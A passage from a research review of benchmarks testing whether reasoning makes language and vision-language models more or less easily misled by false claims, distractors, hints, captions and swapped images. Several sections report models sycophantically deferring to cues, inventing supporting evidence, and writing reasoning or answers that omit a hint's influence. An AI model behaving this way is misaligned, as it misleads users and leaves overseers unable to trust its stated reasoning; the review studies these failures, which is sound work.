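For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct answers lost fell from 42.6% at low effort to 39.9% at medium. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead and both Gemini models easier to mislead. Only the GPT-5.4 comparison includes a setting without reasoning. GPT-5.4's improvement is also fragile. It lost nearly the same number of correct answers at both settings, so the share fell mainly because it started with more correct answers when reasoning.

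The Flash-Lite result is much larger, and greater ability doesn't explain it. At medium effort the model solved an extra 6.6% of the questions, and those answers may have been the easiest to overturn. But even if the model still solved every question it had solved at minimal effort, and the false claims overturned all the new answers, it would also have lost 35.3 of the original 71.0 points. That is about 50%, compared with 37.5% at minimal effort.

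A Gemini model wrote the false claims, which might have made them unusually persuasive to other Gemini models. To check, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite the claims for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 63.0% of its correct answers when shown the rewritten claims and 63.8% when shown the originals.

The wording of the claim mattered more than the effort level. Claims presented as a patient's own belief overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for plain statements with no source and 69.5% for claims presented as guidelines or hospital documents. Among types of content, invented exceptions or contraindications overturned the most correct answers (64.1%), while prominent but irrelevant details overturned far fewer (20.9%). Invented rules may do so much harm because they are easy to apply as a step in an argument, but the comparison pools all effort levels, so it can't show that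 reasoning is responsible.

Reasoning helped more when the model had something to check the claim against. In a second version of the test, the prompt contained a true statement for the right answer and false ones for all the others. GPT-5.4 lost 8.0% of its correct answers without reasoning and 4.2% with it. On a small set of very hard questions, a search tool and instructions to verify sources cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%. Warning models that the added context might be false helped less, reducing losses by 10 to 14 points in three models.

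### Distractors and longer reasoning

Text can also mislead without stating anything false. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. One type asks a trivial counting question, such as how many animals someone with a cat and a dog has, and adds a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. Such details distracted Claude models more as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones.

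This does not establish a general rule about developers. In the medical test a year later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost slightly fewer correct answers with more reasoning effort. Both the models and the tasks had changed, and a model should respond differently to an irrelevant number than to a false medical rule.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops in scores from distractors. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing tests of document retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat, or with a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The passages written to resemble the question lowered the average scores of seven models by 30% to 81%. All seven are reasoning models, so the benchmark scores do not compare reasoning with direct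 answering.

The 81% drop also depends on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, in which one very low score can pull down the whole result. The model, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, scored 10.2% on a retail customer-service task without distractors and 0.8% with the lookalike passages. That one change accounts for most of the drop. With an ordinary average, the model's scores fell by 45%. Using an ordinary average also reduces Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from 38% to 29%, which is still large.

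Lee and colleagues also found that when passages were more similar to the question, traces were longer and accuracy was lower. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing passage could independently lengthen the trace and lead to a wrong answer.

Unrelated text shortens a model's output instead. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long extracts from Shakespeare before mathematics problems. The extracts shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 53% with thinking on, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, but shortened its answers by only 19% with thinking off. In the traces the team read closely, the models dismissed the extracts in a few words and went on to the problem. Most of the shortening came after the models had reached a first answer, when they would normally check it.

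A further experiment tested whether the extra text itself discourages checking. The team cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning traces, then had the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "wait" also appeared about half as often with the longer prompt. A long false document might therefore both supply a wrong claim and cut short the checks that could catch it.

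The extracts reduced accuracy modestly on easier problems. Olmo-3-7B-Think lost 2.0 points on a standard mathematics set, and its Instruct counterpart lost 1.4. The reasoning model lost more, but the difference is too small to account for the gaps in SciAux.

Training on answers alone doesn't always make models easier to distract. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on questions with distractors, its score on questions with lookalike passages rose from 24.6 to 31.5. It reached 33.4 when they also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning trace.

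### Are stronger models easier to mislead?

Some studies find that false context hurts stronger models more. These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, although people sometimes cite them as evidence about it. The strongest models tend to be reasoning models, but they also differ from weaker models in size, training data and much else.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests how one model's hallucinations affect another model when they end up in its prompt. It pairs 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with true background text and with altered versions of that text, each containing one planted error. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 points lower with the errors than with the true text. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Larger models lost more points than smaller ones in the same family, which *PHRBench* calls a "strong-model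 trap".

Whether larger models are more easily misled depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell by 4.0 points in the smallest model and 8.0 in the largest, but relative to each model's starting accuracy, the drops were similar, at 16% and 15%. In Qwen3, the relative drop did rise, from 5% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 19% in the 235-billion-parameter one. But the largest relative drop was 31%, in GLM-4-9B-Chat, one of the weaker models, while GPT-5.2 lost 27%.

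*PHRBench* measures the effect of false text against a baseline of true text. A model that makes good use of true background will therefore show a large drop even if it does no worse with false text than with the question alone.

GPT-5.2's result also doesn't look like a product of long reasoning. Its responses to the altered prompts averaged 45 tokens, the shortest of any model in the test, although that count might not include hidden reasoning. Qwen3-235B averaged 415 tokens and lost 10.8 points. It explicitly corrected the planted error in 39% of its responses, but only 25% of its responses both corrected the error and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2 explicitly corrected the error in under 4% of its responses.

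Misleading text that presented outdated scientific theories hardly affected accuracy, while text that misreported the conditions of the problem reduced it most. A model can use what it already knows to reject an outdated theory. General knowledge helps less when the text misstates a condition, and the model has to compare two parts of its prompt to find the error.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for wrong hints on hard mathematics problems. Stronger models followed the hints more often, and the much older GPT-3.5 never did. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed 24% to 32% of the hints. According to the paper, to follow a hint a model needs some ability to construct an argument that leads to the hinted answer. If so, GPT-3.5's record on the hard problems reflects a lack of ability more than resistance to hints.

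### Evidence that reasoning reduces susceptibility

Sycophancy is going along with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied how chain-of-thought reasoning affects it on factual tasks and matters of opinion. Reasoning generally made the final answers less sycophantic, but in some cases the models used it to justify the user's view, with calculation errors or one-sided arguments. In three open models, the tendency to give in changed during the reasoning rather than being settled when the model read the prompt.

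More computation at the time of answering also seems to protect models against deliberate attacks. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) cites experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini withstood adversarial attacks such as jailbreaks better than earlier models. With more computation, they became more robust to many types of attack. These results may not carry over to false facts, because resisting a jailbreak means keeping to a rule that the developer trained the model to follow, which is a different task from deciding whether a medical guideline is genuine.

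### How strongly a hint pulls

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026; not the Guo of the DeepSeek-R1 paper) used repeated sampling to measure how strongly a hint shifts a model's answers, which accuracy figures don't show. They added one sentence to multiple-choice questions, saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thinks the answer is a particular option. The hinted option could be right or wrong. They tested three small reasoning models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, always with thinking on. For each question, they ran the two main models 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint, then counted how often each option came up.

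They measured the change in log-odds. If a model picks an option with probability p, then

log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and their results fit a simple rule:

log-odds with hint = log-odds without hint + source strength + susceptibility

Source strength depends only on who gives the hint. Susceptibility depends on the question and the hinted option, and averages zero. On average, a hint from a given source adds about the same amount to the log-odds of the hinted option whatever probability the model initially gave it, at least between 10% and 90%.

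For Qwen 3.5-2B, the dog's opinion added about 2.4 to an option's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 11. An option that the model chose 10% of the time would rise to 55%, one at 50% to 92%, and one at 90% to 99%. The odds grow by the same factor each time, but the increase ranges from 45 percentage points to 9. If thinking makes a wrong option very unlikely without the hint, a hint towards it will turn few correct answers into wrong ones, even if it multiplies the odds by just as much.

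On average, the dog's and the friend's hints had almost identical effects, and the professor's had a somewhat larger one. Effects varied widely between questions, but the friend's hint usually worked well on the same questions as the dog's. The correlation between their effects across questions ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 in the three models.

The models made poor use of information about a source's reliability. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should change the log-odds of the hinted option by log(3r / (1 − r)). This is zero when r is 25%, the rate of guessing, and negative below that. Yet Qwen and Gemma moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt described the source as right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds,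 but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved answers slightly towards the hinted option on average.

The models can interpret a plain denial, since they chose an option less often when the professor said it was not the answer. In some traces, they treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction, which suggests that part of the effect is compliance. Guo and colleagues propose that training can produce this habit by rewarding models for following hints. When they rewarded a toy network equally for following a useful source and a worthless one, it developed a clear response to the worthless one. They lacked the checkpoints to test this in the real models.

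In the medical test, by contrast, a patient's belief overturned about a quarter as many answers as an official-looking claim did, so larger models do seem to distinguish between sources. Guo and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards, and thinking was always on, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning makes models more or less easily misled.

### Whether the trace admits the influence

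Chua and Evans tested whether someone reading a model's reasoning could tell that a cue in the question had changed its answer. They compared three reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and kept the cases where the model switched to the cued answer. Another language model then judged whether the first model had written that the cue influenced its choice. Just repeating the professor's opinion did not count. All the models wrote out their reasoning, so the test compares kinds of training rather than the effect of turning thinking on or off.

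DeepSeek-R1 described the professor cue's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The other two reasoning models did so in 47% and 68% of cases, and no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%. Models mentioned the influence of other cues less often. When a black square marked the suggested option, the three reasoning models mentioned its influence in 17% to 35% of cases. When the user asked whether the model was sure, hardly any model named the question as its reason for changing its answer.

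Part of the difference may come from what developers reward. In training, they often score an ordinary chat model's whole response, and a response that admits to deferring to a professor may look worse than a confident one. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one with the admission and one without. Excluding ties, it preferred the response without the admission in 63% to 71% of pairs. A system that checks only the final answer would score both equally. Models can also learn to admit the influence by imitation. A version of Llama-70B fine-tuned on R1's traces admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original almost never did.

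Reasoning models often mention a misleading hint in their thinking trace but not in their answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which the final answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models matched a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the trace contained words related to the hint and the visible answer did not. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. The share of cases in which only the trace contained them varied widely by model. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Models often cited a professor in their answers, but tended to leave out information that the prompt described as leaked or unauthorised.

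These percentages come from keyword searches, which are imprecise. Words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent" also appear in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens is far more likely to contain them than a short answer is. A trace that called the professor mistaken would also count as acknowledging the hint. Young's selection is also looser than Chua and Evans's, because it counts a model as influenced even if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The broad finding that someone who reads only the answers will miss many signs of a hint is more reliable than the exact percentages.

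Both studies calculated how often models admitted using a cue only over cases where the model had given the hinted answer, so R1's 59% doesn't measure how often the professor swayed it. The reasoning models typically switched to the cued answer in about 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the cue. In one of Chua and Evans's examples, Alibaba's QwQ model reasons that the correct answer fits best, notes that the professor chose another, and gives the professor's answer.

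Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. Most of those reasoning traces then introduced small errors while gathering support for the claim, and later steps built on the errors. In 43% of all the responses, the trace selected or misrepresented evidence in the claim's favour. About 12% invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or a report.

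## Misleading text beside an image

A model can reject a false caption by looking at the photo, whereas it needs outside knowledge to reject a false medical guideline. Yet captions, printed labels and plain false statements all sometimes mislead current vision-language models. It is less clear that reasoning makes this worse. Some reasoning models lose more accuracy than non-reasoning ones, but the models compared were trained differently. Two experiments that turned thinking on and off in the same model found no clear sign that thinking made it easier to mislead.

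### Wrong captions on spatial questions

Zhao and colleagues at Apple tested the effect of wrong captions using questions from eight existing benchmarks. Most of the questions test basic visual skills, such as counting chairs or judging whether a cat is to the left or right of a sofa. For most questions, a program picked a wrong answer option at random and turned it into a caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs." The researchers put the caption before the question and left the image unchanged.

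The misleading captions substantially lowered the accuracy of the reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Without a caption, the five models scored between 94% and 97% on WhatsUp, a set of simple questions about where one object is relative to another, so poor visual perception can't be the main reason for the drop. The uninformative caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged, so the presence of extra text can't be the reason either.

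The disclaimer "But I could be wrong" helped when captions were wrong and hurt when they were correct, so it seems to make the models discount any caption. A model that can see the picture doesn't need to guess how reliable the caption is, so this policy would make more sense for someone who couldn't see it.

The models might also have been unsure which source to trust and chosen the caption's answer only because they had to answer. To test this, the team added an "I'm not sure" option and told the models to use it when in doubt. With wrong captions, the models chose it for 0.3% to 9.9% of questions on average, at most 2.7 points more often than without captions. Average accuracy fell slightly further in all five models. So most of the errors did not happen just because the models were forced to choose an answer.

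A model's initial confidence only roughly predicted which answers would stay correct when the caption was wrong. Each comparison paired a question that a model still answered correctly with the wrong caption and one that it got wrong. The question it still answered correctly had the higher initial probability for the correct option in 64% to 73% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

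The thinking traces help explain this. Models that answered wrongly had usually treated the caption as fact in their traces, while those that answered correctly usually hadn't mentioned it. In one example of a correct answer, a false caption placed an orange cat lower than a white boat. VLAA-Thinker, one of the five models, wrote that the cat was on a bench and the boat was on the water, and correctly chose the boat. In both cases, the traces usually didn't point out that the caption and photo disagreed, which is the step that is supposed to make reasoning protective.

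### The fine-tuned models and their base

Zhao and colleagues also report exact figures comparing the reasoning models with their base on a different task. The model reads a description, such as "girl with pink shirt eating at the table", and draws a box around the matching part of the photo. The test has 9,602 descriptions. The misleading version adds a sentence about "an object" on the opposite side of the image from the correct object.

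The score is the area that the drawn box and the correct box share, divided by the area they cover together. In the table, a box counts as on target if its score is at least one half. The last column is the share of boxes whose centre moved in the false direction when the sentence was added.

| Model | On target without the sentence (%) | Relative loss of overlap (%) | Moved in the false direction (%) |
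|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (base) | 86.4 | 6 | 34 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1 | 6 | 31 |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4 | 13 | 32 |
| SpaceR | 75.6 | 39 | 57 |
| Video-R1 | 49.7 | 52 | 70 |
| InternVL3-8B (second base) | 75.7 | 20 | 56 |
| SenseNova-SI (from InternVL3-8B) | 89.7 | 2 | 26 |

Three of the four Qwen fine-tunes lost a larger share of their overlap than the base model did, and the fourth, VLAA-Thinker, lost the same share. The result for Vision-R1 is marginal. Its overlap fell by 0.065, compared with 0.049 for the base model, and its relative loss is larger mainly because its boxes were less accurate to begin with. Its boxes were also no more likely than the base model's to move in the false direction.

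SpaceR and Video-R1 were clearly easier to mislead than the base, but reasoning may not be the cause. Their developers trained both on video questions, and both had become worse at drawing boxes even without the false sentence. VLAA-Thinker kept the base model's skill at the task and its resistance to being misled. Training can also make a large difference without a thinking trace. In the InternVL pair, SenseNova-SI had further training in spatial reasoning but none in writing a thinking trace, and it lost far less to the false sentence than its base did.

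SpaceR's result doesn't generalise to the same team's multiple-choice questions, where it was one of two models that tended to keep a fairly high probability on the correct option despite misleading text. The box task may also be a poor test of deference, because the added sentence is often true. Most photos have some object on each side, so the sentence misleads only a model that assumes it refers to the object in the description.

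The closed models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy from wrong captions than the open reasoning models did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The closed models often noticed that the caption conflicted with the image, but they didn't always resolve the conflict well. In one case, a model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

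All four closed models reason at length, so long reasoning doesn't inevitably lead a model to trust captions over pictures. But without non-reasoning versions for comparison, we can't tell whether reasoning helped these models resist false captions or they resisted despite it. Training one open model on a mixture of true and false captions brought its accuracy with wrong captions close to its normal level.

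### Names printed in the image

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, put the text inside the picture. They first showed models altered images of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. Five models averaged 17% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers were the number found in the unaltered version. The team then printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each image and asked again.

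The name works through the language prior, which links the brand to a logo that normally has three stripes, and not by giving a wrong count. The accuracies in the table are published figures, and the relative drops and changes in odds are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy without / with the name (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 16.02 / 12.04 | 3.98 | 25 | 1.4 |
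| o3 (thinking) | 18.50 / 12.09 | 6.41 | 35 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini (thinking) | 20.25 / 13.69 | 6.56 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (non-thinking) | 16.59 / 13.78 | 2.81 | 17 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (non-thinking) | 13.88 / 11.21 | 2.67 | 19 | 1.3 |

The thinking models lost more on every measure. The larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since o4-mini's and Claude's average accuracy varied by less than a point across five runs without the name.

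As with thinking mode in SciAux, the larger drop can also be described as a lost advantage. The thinking models averaged 3.0 points more than the other two without the printed name, but only 0.1 points more with it. Their whole advantage came from one of the seven tasks, counting the pieces on altered chessboards, where they averaged 38% and the other two averaged 9%. If much of the drop caused by the names was on that task, the thinking models would lose more simply because they had more correct answers to lose.

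The five models also differ in much more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional thinking mode, so comparing its results with thinking on and off would have been a better test. And o3, which was in the "thinking" group, used no reasoning tokens in 36% of cases in the experiment without names.

Another experiment by Vo and colleagues goes against the idea that reasoning models simply trust text more. They showed each model two animals, one normal and one with an extra leg, each with a correct written leg count, before asking about a third animal that also had an extra leg. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. When the team added stronger labels and a hint that the third animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% and o4-mini 8.3%.

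Some of o4-mini's responses included doubts about whether the labels were right. With the hint, the familiar number fell from 97% to 13% of its answers, but the model still miscounted. Here the text was true and would have helped, but the reasoning model didn't follow it. In both experiments, the model may have relied on its prior, which the printed name reinforced and the labels contradicted.

### Printed numbers and other decoys

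*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 images that each invite a particular wrong count. In one, six bottles stand in packaging printed with the number 24. Others contain mirrors, lookalike objects or regular rows that tempt the viewer to multiply. The team recorded the tempting wrong number, or decoy, in advance, which made it easy to measure whether a model followed the cue. They kept an image only if three frontier models all miscounted it and at least one of them gave the decoy.

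The six models in the main comparison scored between 17% and 43%, and five of them gave the decoy more often than the correct count. The team then added different instructions to the same questions. A matched instruction, such as "Ignore numbers written in the image," described the trap without giving the answer. A generic instruction was only to count carefully, and a mismatched one described a different kind of trap.

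| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: accuracy / decoy answers (%) | GPT-6 Astra: accuracy / decoy answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 / 37.3 | 43.1 / 40.2 |
| Generic | 34.6 / 33.5 | 46.2 / 35.6 |
| Mismatched | 34.7 / 32.5 | 44.8 / 34.1 |
| Matched | 44.4 / 21.5 | 65.2 / 17.0 |

The matched instruction didn't improve results by making the models write more. Gemini wrote about as many tokens with the generic instruction as with the matched one, and GPT-6 Astra wrote slightly more with the generic one. Both models could do much of the counting when told what to leave out, but they often didn't identify it on their own.

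Printed numbers, the kind of decoy closest to a false caption, were an exception. On those images, even generic and mismatched instructions raised accuracy by about 11 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any request to count can stop a model from just reading the number off the packaging.

Some of the questions are ambiguous, which makes the errors less serious. For example, "How many bottles are there?" could refer to the bottles in view or the contents of a full pack. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.6% in a single run, with some of the largest improvements on images with printed numbers.

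The team also tested a version of Qwen3.8 with thinking on and off. With the decoys in view and no instruction, thinking raised accuracy from 12.7% to 27.2%. But it also raised the gain from the matched instruction, from 9.0 points to 20.8. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more thinking widens the gap between what a model can do and what it does unprompted.

A simpler explanation is that thinking improved the counting and left the choice of what to count as it was. To get the right answer, a model has to pick the right objects and then count them correctly:

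accuracy = chance of picking the right objects × chance of counting them correctly

If thinking improves only the second factor, accuracy should rise in the same proportion with and without the instruction. It rose from 21.6% to 48.0% with the instruction, a factor of 2.2, and by a factor of 2.1 without it. Raising both accuracies in similar proportion widens the gap between them in percentage points. On this reading, thinking made Qwen3.8 neither more nor less likely to fall for a decoy. However, these totals pool seven kinds of decoys, of which printed numbers are only one.

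### A false statement about an illusion

In the optical illusion experiment, Watanabe put a false statement in the prompt. For an image of two equally long lines, Watanabe might state that the bottom line is slightly longer and then ask, "Even so, which line looks longer?" The models could answer "top", "bottom" or "same". The experiment covered 25 classic illusions and control images from which Watanabe had removed the elements that create the illusion.

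When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a side on the control images, it named the one in the false statement 84% of the time, both with thinking off and with thinking available. This is weak evidence that thinking makes no difference, because Sonnet rarely thought even when it could, which dilutes any effect, and the confidence intervals are roughly 30 points wide. The figure also excludes every answer of "same", which was correct on most of these images, so it doesn't measure how often Sonnet was misled overall.

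The wording is also awkward because "even so" can suggest that the answer should differ from the statement just given. This seems to be why Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking off, named the side opposite the one in the false statement 69% of the time.

The effect of a false statement depended heavily on the image. When the illusion suggested one answer and the false statement suggested the other, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side matched the illusion. Sonnet usually followed the same kind of statement when the image was plain, but mostly followed the illusion when the two conflicted.

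Thinking helped in other parts of the experiment. A warning not to be fooled by appearances reduced illusion answers most when thinking was available. When one line, disc or patch really did differ by 10%, Haiku identified the right one in 77% of calls with thinking off and 100% with thinking on.

### Mentioning a cue without resisting it

Chua and Evans found with text questions that reasoning models are more likely than other models to mention that a hint influenced them. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that mention a cue are also better at resisting it. Its questions covered the colours of polygons and recoloured objects in photos, among other subjects, and the models were asked to explain their reasoning. The study compared marks on the image that indicated a wrong answer with a written hint that indicated the same wrong answer.

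The table shows the polygon results only for scenes that the model answered correctly without any cue. In an unacknowledged error, the model gave the endorsed wrong answer and its explanation mentioned neither cue.

| Model (scenes) | Errors, marks only / marks and hint (%) | Unacknowledged errors, marks only / marks and hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (50) | 88 / 98 | 80 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (48) | 17 / 50 | 4 / 0 |
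| InternVL3.5-8B (33) | 94 / 100 | 12 / 0 |
| Gemma3-4B (18) | 83 / 89 | 39 / 61 |

When the written hint was added to the marks, Qwen2.5-VL made more errors but acknowledged the cues far more often. Counting only unacknowledged errors would have shown a large improvement. The problem is even clearer with Qwen3.5, whose explanations mentioned at least one cue in all 48 scenes when both were present, although it followed the cues in exactly half of them.

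An explanation can also mention one cue and leave out another. Qwen2.5-VL followed the two cues in 49 scenes. Its explanations mentioned only the written hint in 35 of those scenes and mentioned the marks on the image in only eight. When an explanation left out the marks, the model may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them without reporting them.

A prompt telling the models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably reduce their errors. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL's unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero, but it still chose the wrong answer 39 times. On the recoloured photos, its error rate rose from 83% to 95%. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

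Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a written hint attributed to an earlier annotator who might be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL became much more likely to mention the hint, but it made 43 errors on 49 scenes with either wording. In the Apple team's study, by contrast, a disclaimer improved accuracy. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, and the wording here changed the hint's source as well as its certainty.

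Qwen2.5-VL got only half of these polygon questions right without any cue. Each question had five options, so some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Newer and stronger models did much better on the recoloured photos. A GPT-6 model followed the two cues in none of 48 cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in two of 49. On the polygons, the same two models still had error rates of 35% and 42%.

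The team also tested what a trace has to contain to protect a model from the cues. For 50 recoloured photos, it kept the misleading cues in the prompt and put different text at the start of Qwen2.5-VL's response. The model got three answers right when its response began with the explanation it had given under the influence of the cues, and 30 when it began with the explanation it had given without them. It got 38 right when given only the answer from that second explanation, but just one when given the rest of the explanation, which described how to look at the image. At least on this task, writing down the right answer early protected the model.

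### How consistent the gap is

For cues in the prompt or the image, the evidence for a gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is inconsistent and depends heavily on the type of comparison. Reasoning models usually did worse than non-reasoning models with different weights, as in the box task and with the printed names. But in other comparisons of this type, VLAA-Thinker was as robust as its base, and o4-mini resisted helpful text that GPT-4.1 used. When the same weights were run with and without thinking, thinking made no visible difference to which side Sonnet chose and roughly doubled Qwen3.8's accuracy on images with decoys. Neither result shows how thinking affects a model that sees a false caption.

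A direct test would show one model the same photos with and without false captions, with thinking on and off, and compare the two modes on the photos that both get right without a caption. Zhao and colleagues tested wrong captions and an empty thinking block on the same five models, but separately, so their results don't show whether the models would have resisted the captions better without a reasoning trace.

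Differences in ability might once have been less of a problem for such a test than for one using only text. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that reasoning in text had not yet brought notable gains on visual questions, so the two modes would have started from similar accuracy. But Qwen3.8's improvement on counting suggests that this no longer holds for newer models.

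The timing of the false statement may also matter. All the cues here come before the model's first answer, whereas in gaslighting a user insists afterwards that a correct answer is wrong. The closest comparison is a neutral follow-up in which Vo and colleagues asked the models to double-check their counts. Accuracy rose in all five models, by an average of 2.4 points in the thinking models and 3.2 in the others. But the follow-up contained no false claim, so it doesn't show whether the models would give in to one.

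## When the false statement is in the model's own reasoning

Researchers have found the largest gaps between reasoning models and instruct models when the false statement is in the model's own thinking trace rather than in a caption or prompt. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers present the earlier reasoning to the model.

### Changing the picture halfway through

In VisualSwap, Shi and colleagues let the model answer a question about an image, then replace the image with a nearly identical one for which the answer is different. They keep everything the model wrote and add a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again". The model then continues the same response. The software reprocesses the whole context with the new image, so the only record of the original image is the model's own text.

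One question is whether the bar labelled "Burlywood" is the shortest in a chart. In the first chart it isn't, and the model correctly answers no after estimating the length of each bar. In the second chart it is the shortest. The model writes that it will check, but then repeats the lengths from the first chart and answers no again.

The test has 800 pairs of nearly identical images, 200 from each of four collections of visual mathematics and expert-level questions. Annotators used an image generator to make the altered versions. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the important difference every time.

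The table shows the six models that come in both variants. The accuracies and drops are published averages over the four collections, and the relative drops are calculated from them.

| Model | Instruct: accuracy without old trace / after swap (%) | Thinking: accuracy without old trace / after swap (%) | Drop, Instruct / Thinking (points) | Relative drop, Instruct / Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
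| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 / 46.6 | 76.0 / 36.6 | 22.5 / 39.4 | 33 / 52 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 / 49.6 | 81.1 / 26.6 | 20.9 / 54.5 | 30 / 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 / 61.8 | 84.9 / 36.6 | 17.9 / 48.3 | 22 / 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 / 61.3 | 88.8 / 34.1 | 19.9 / 54.6 | 25 / 61 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3 / 29.0 | 79.9 / 19.6 | 34.3 / 60.3 | 54 / 75 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4 / 21.4 | 69.8 / 27.4 | 27.0 / 42.4 | 56 / 61 |

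Shi and colleagues describe the Thinking models as "nearly 3x more vulnerable". That fits Qwen3-VL-32B, where the drop grows from 17.9 to 48.3 points, a factor of 2.7. But for ERNIE-4.5-VL the drop grows by a factor of only 1.8, from 34.3 to 60.3 points, and averaged over the six pairs it roughly doubles, from 23.8 to 49.9 points.

In SciAux, the thinking mode lost more points but usually still scored higher. Here, five of the six Thinking models score higher than their Instruct counterparts without the false statement but lower with it, so greater ability can't explain the gap. The exception is Kimi-VL, whose Thinking version still scores 6 points higher with the false statement and has only a slightly larger relative drop.

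The gap is much smaller between models that share a base. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct lost 19.3 points, while two reasoning models that other groups fine-tuned from it, OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker, lost 21.8 and 29.3. The ERNIE pair is the least certain match, because the researchers' model list links its "Instruct" entry to a base checkpoint. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two images it uses for the accuracy without the old trace. A model's accuracy on the two images differs by at most 6.3 points, so all six Thinking models in the table have the larger drop either way. OpenVLThinker's disadvantage, however, would disappear with the other image.

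Two further checks suggest that the models were reusing their old reasoning and not just making new mistakes. When Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got both the first image and the swapped one wrong, it repeated its error in 72 of 80 cases. The Instruct version repeated its error in 48 of 92 such cases. When the researchers swapped in a completely unrelated picture, the Instruct model detected the change in 70.4% of cases and the Thinking model in only 35.6%.

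VisualSwap is artificial, however, because pictures don't normally change while a model is writing about them. Relying on an earlier reading is usually sensible and saves effort. A model that misses a swap might still catch its own error.

### The length of the old trace

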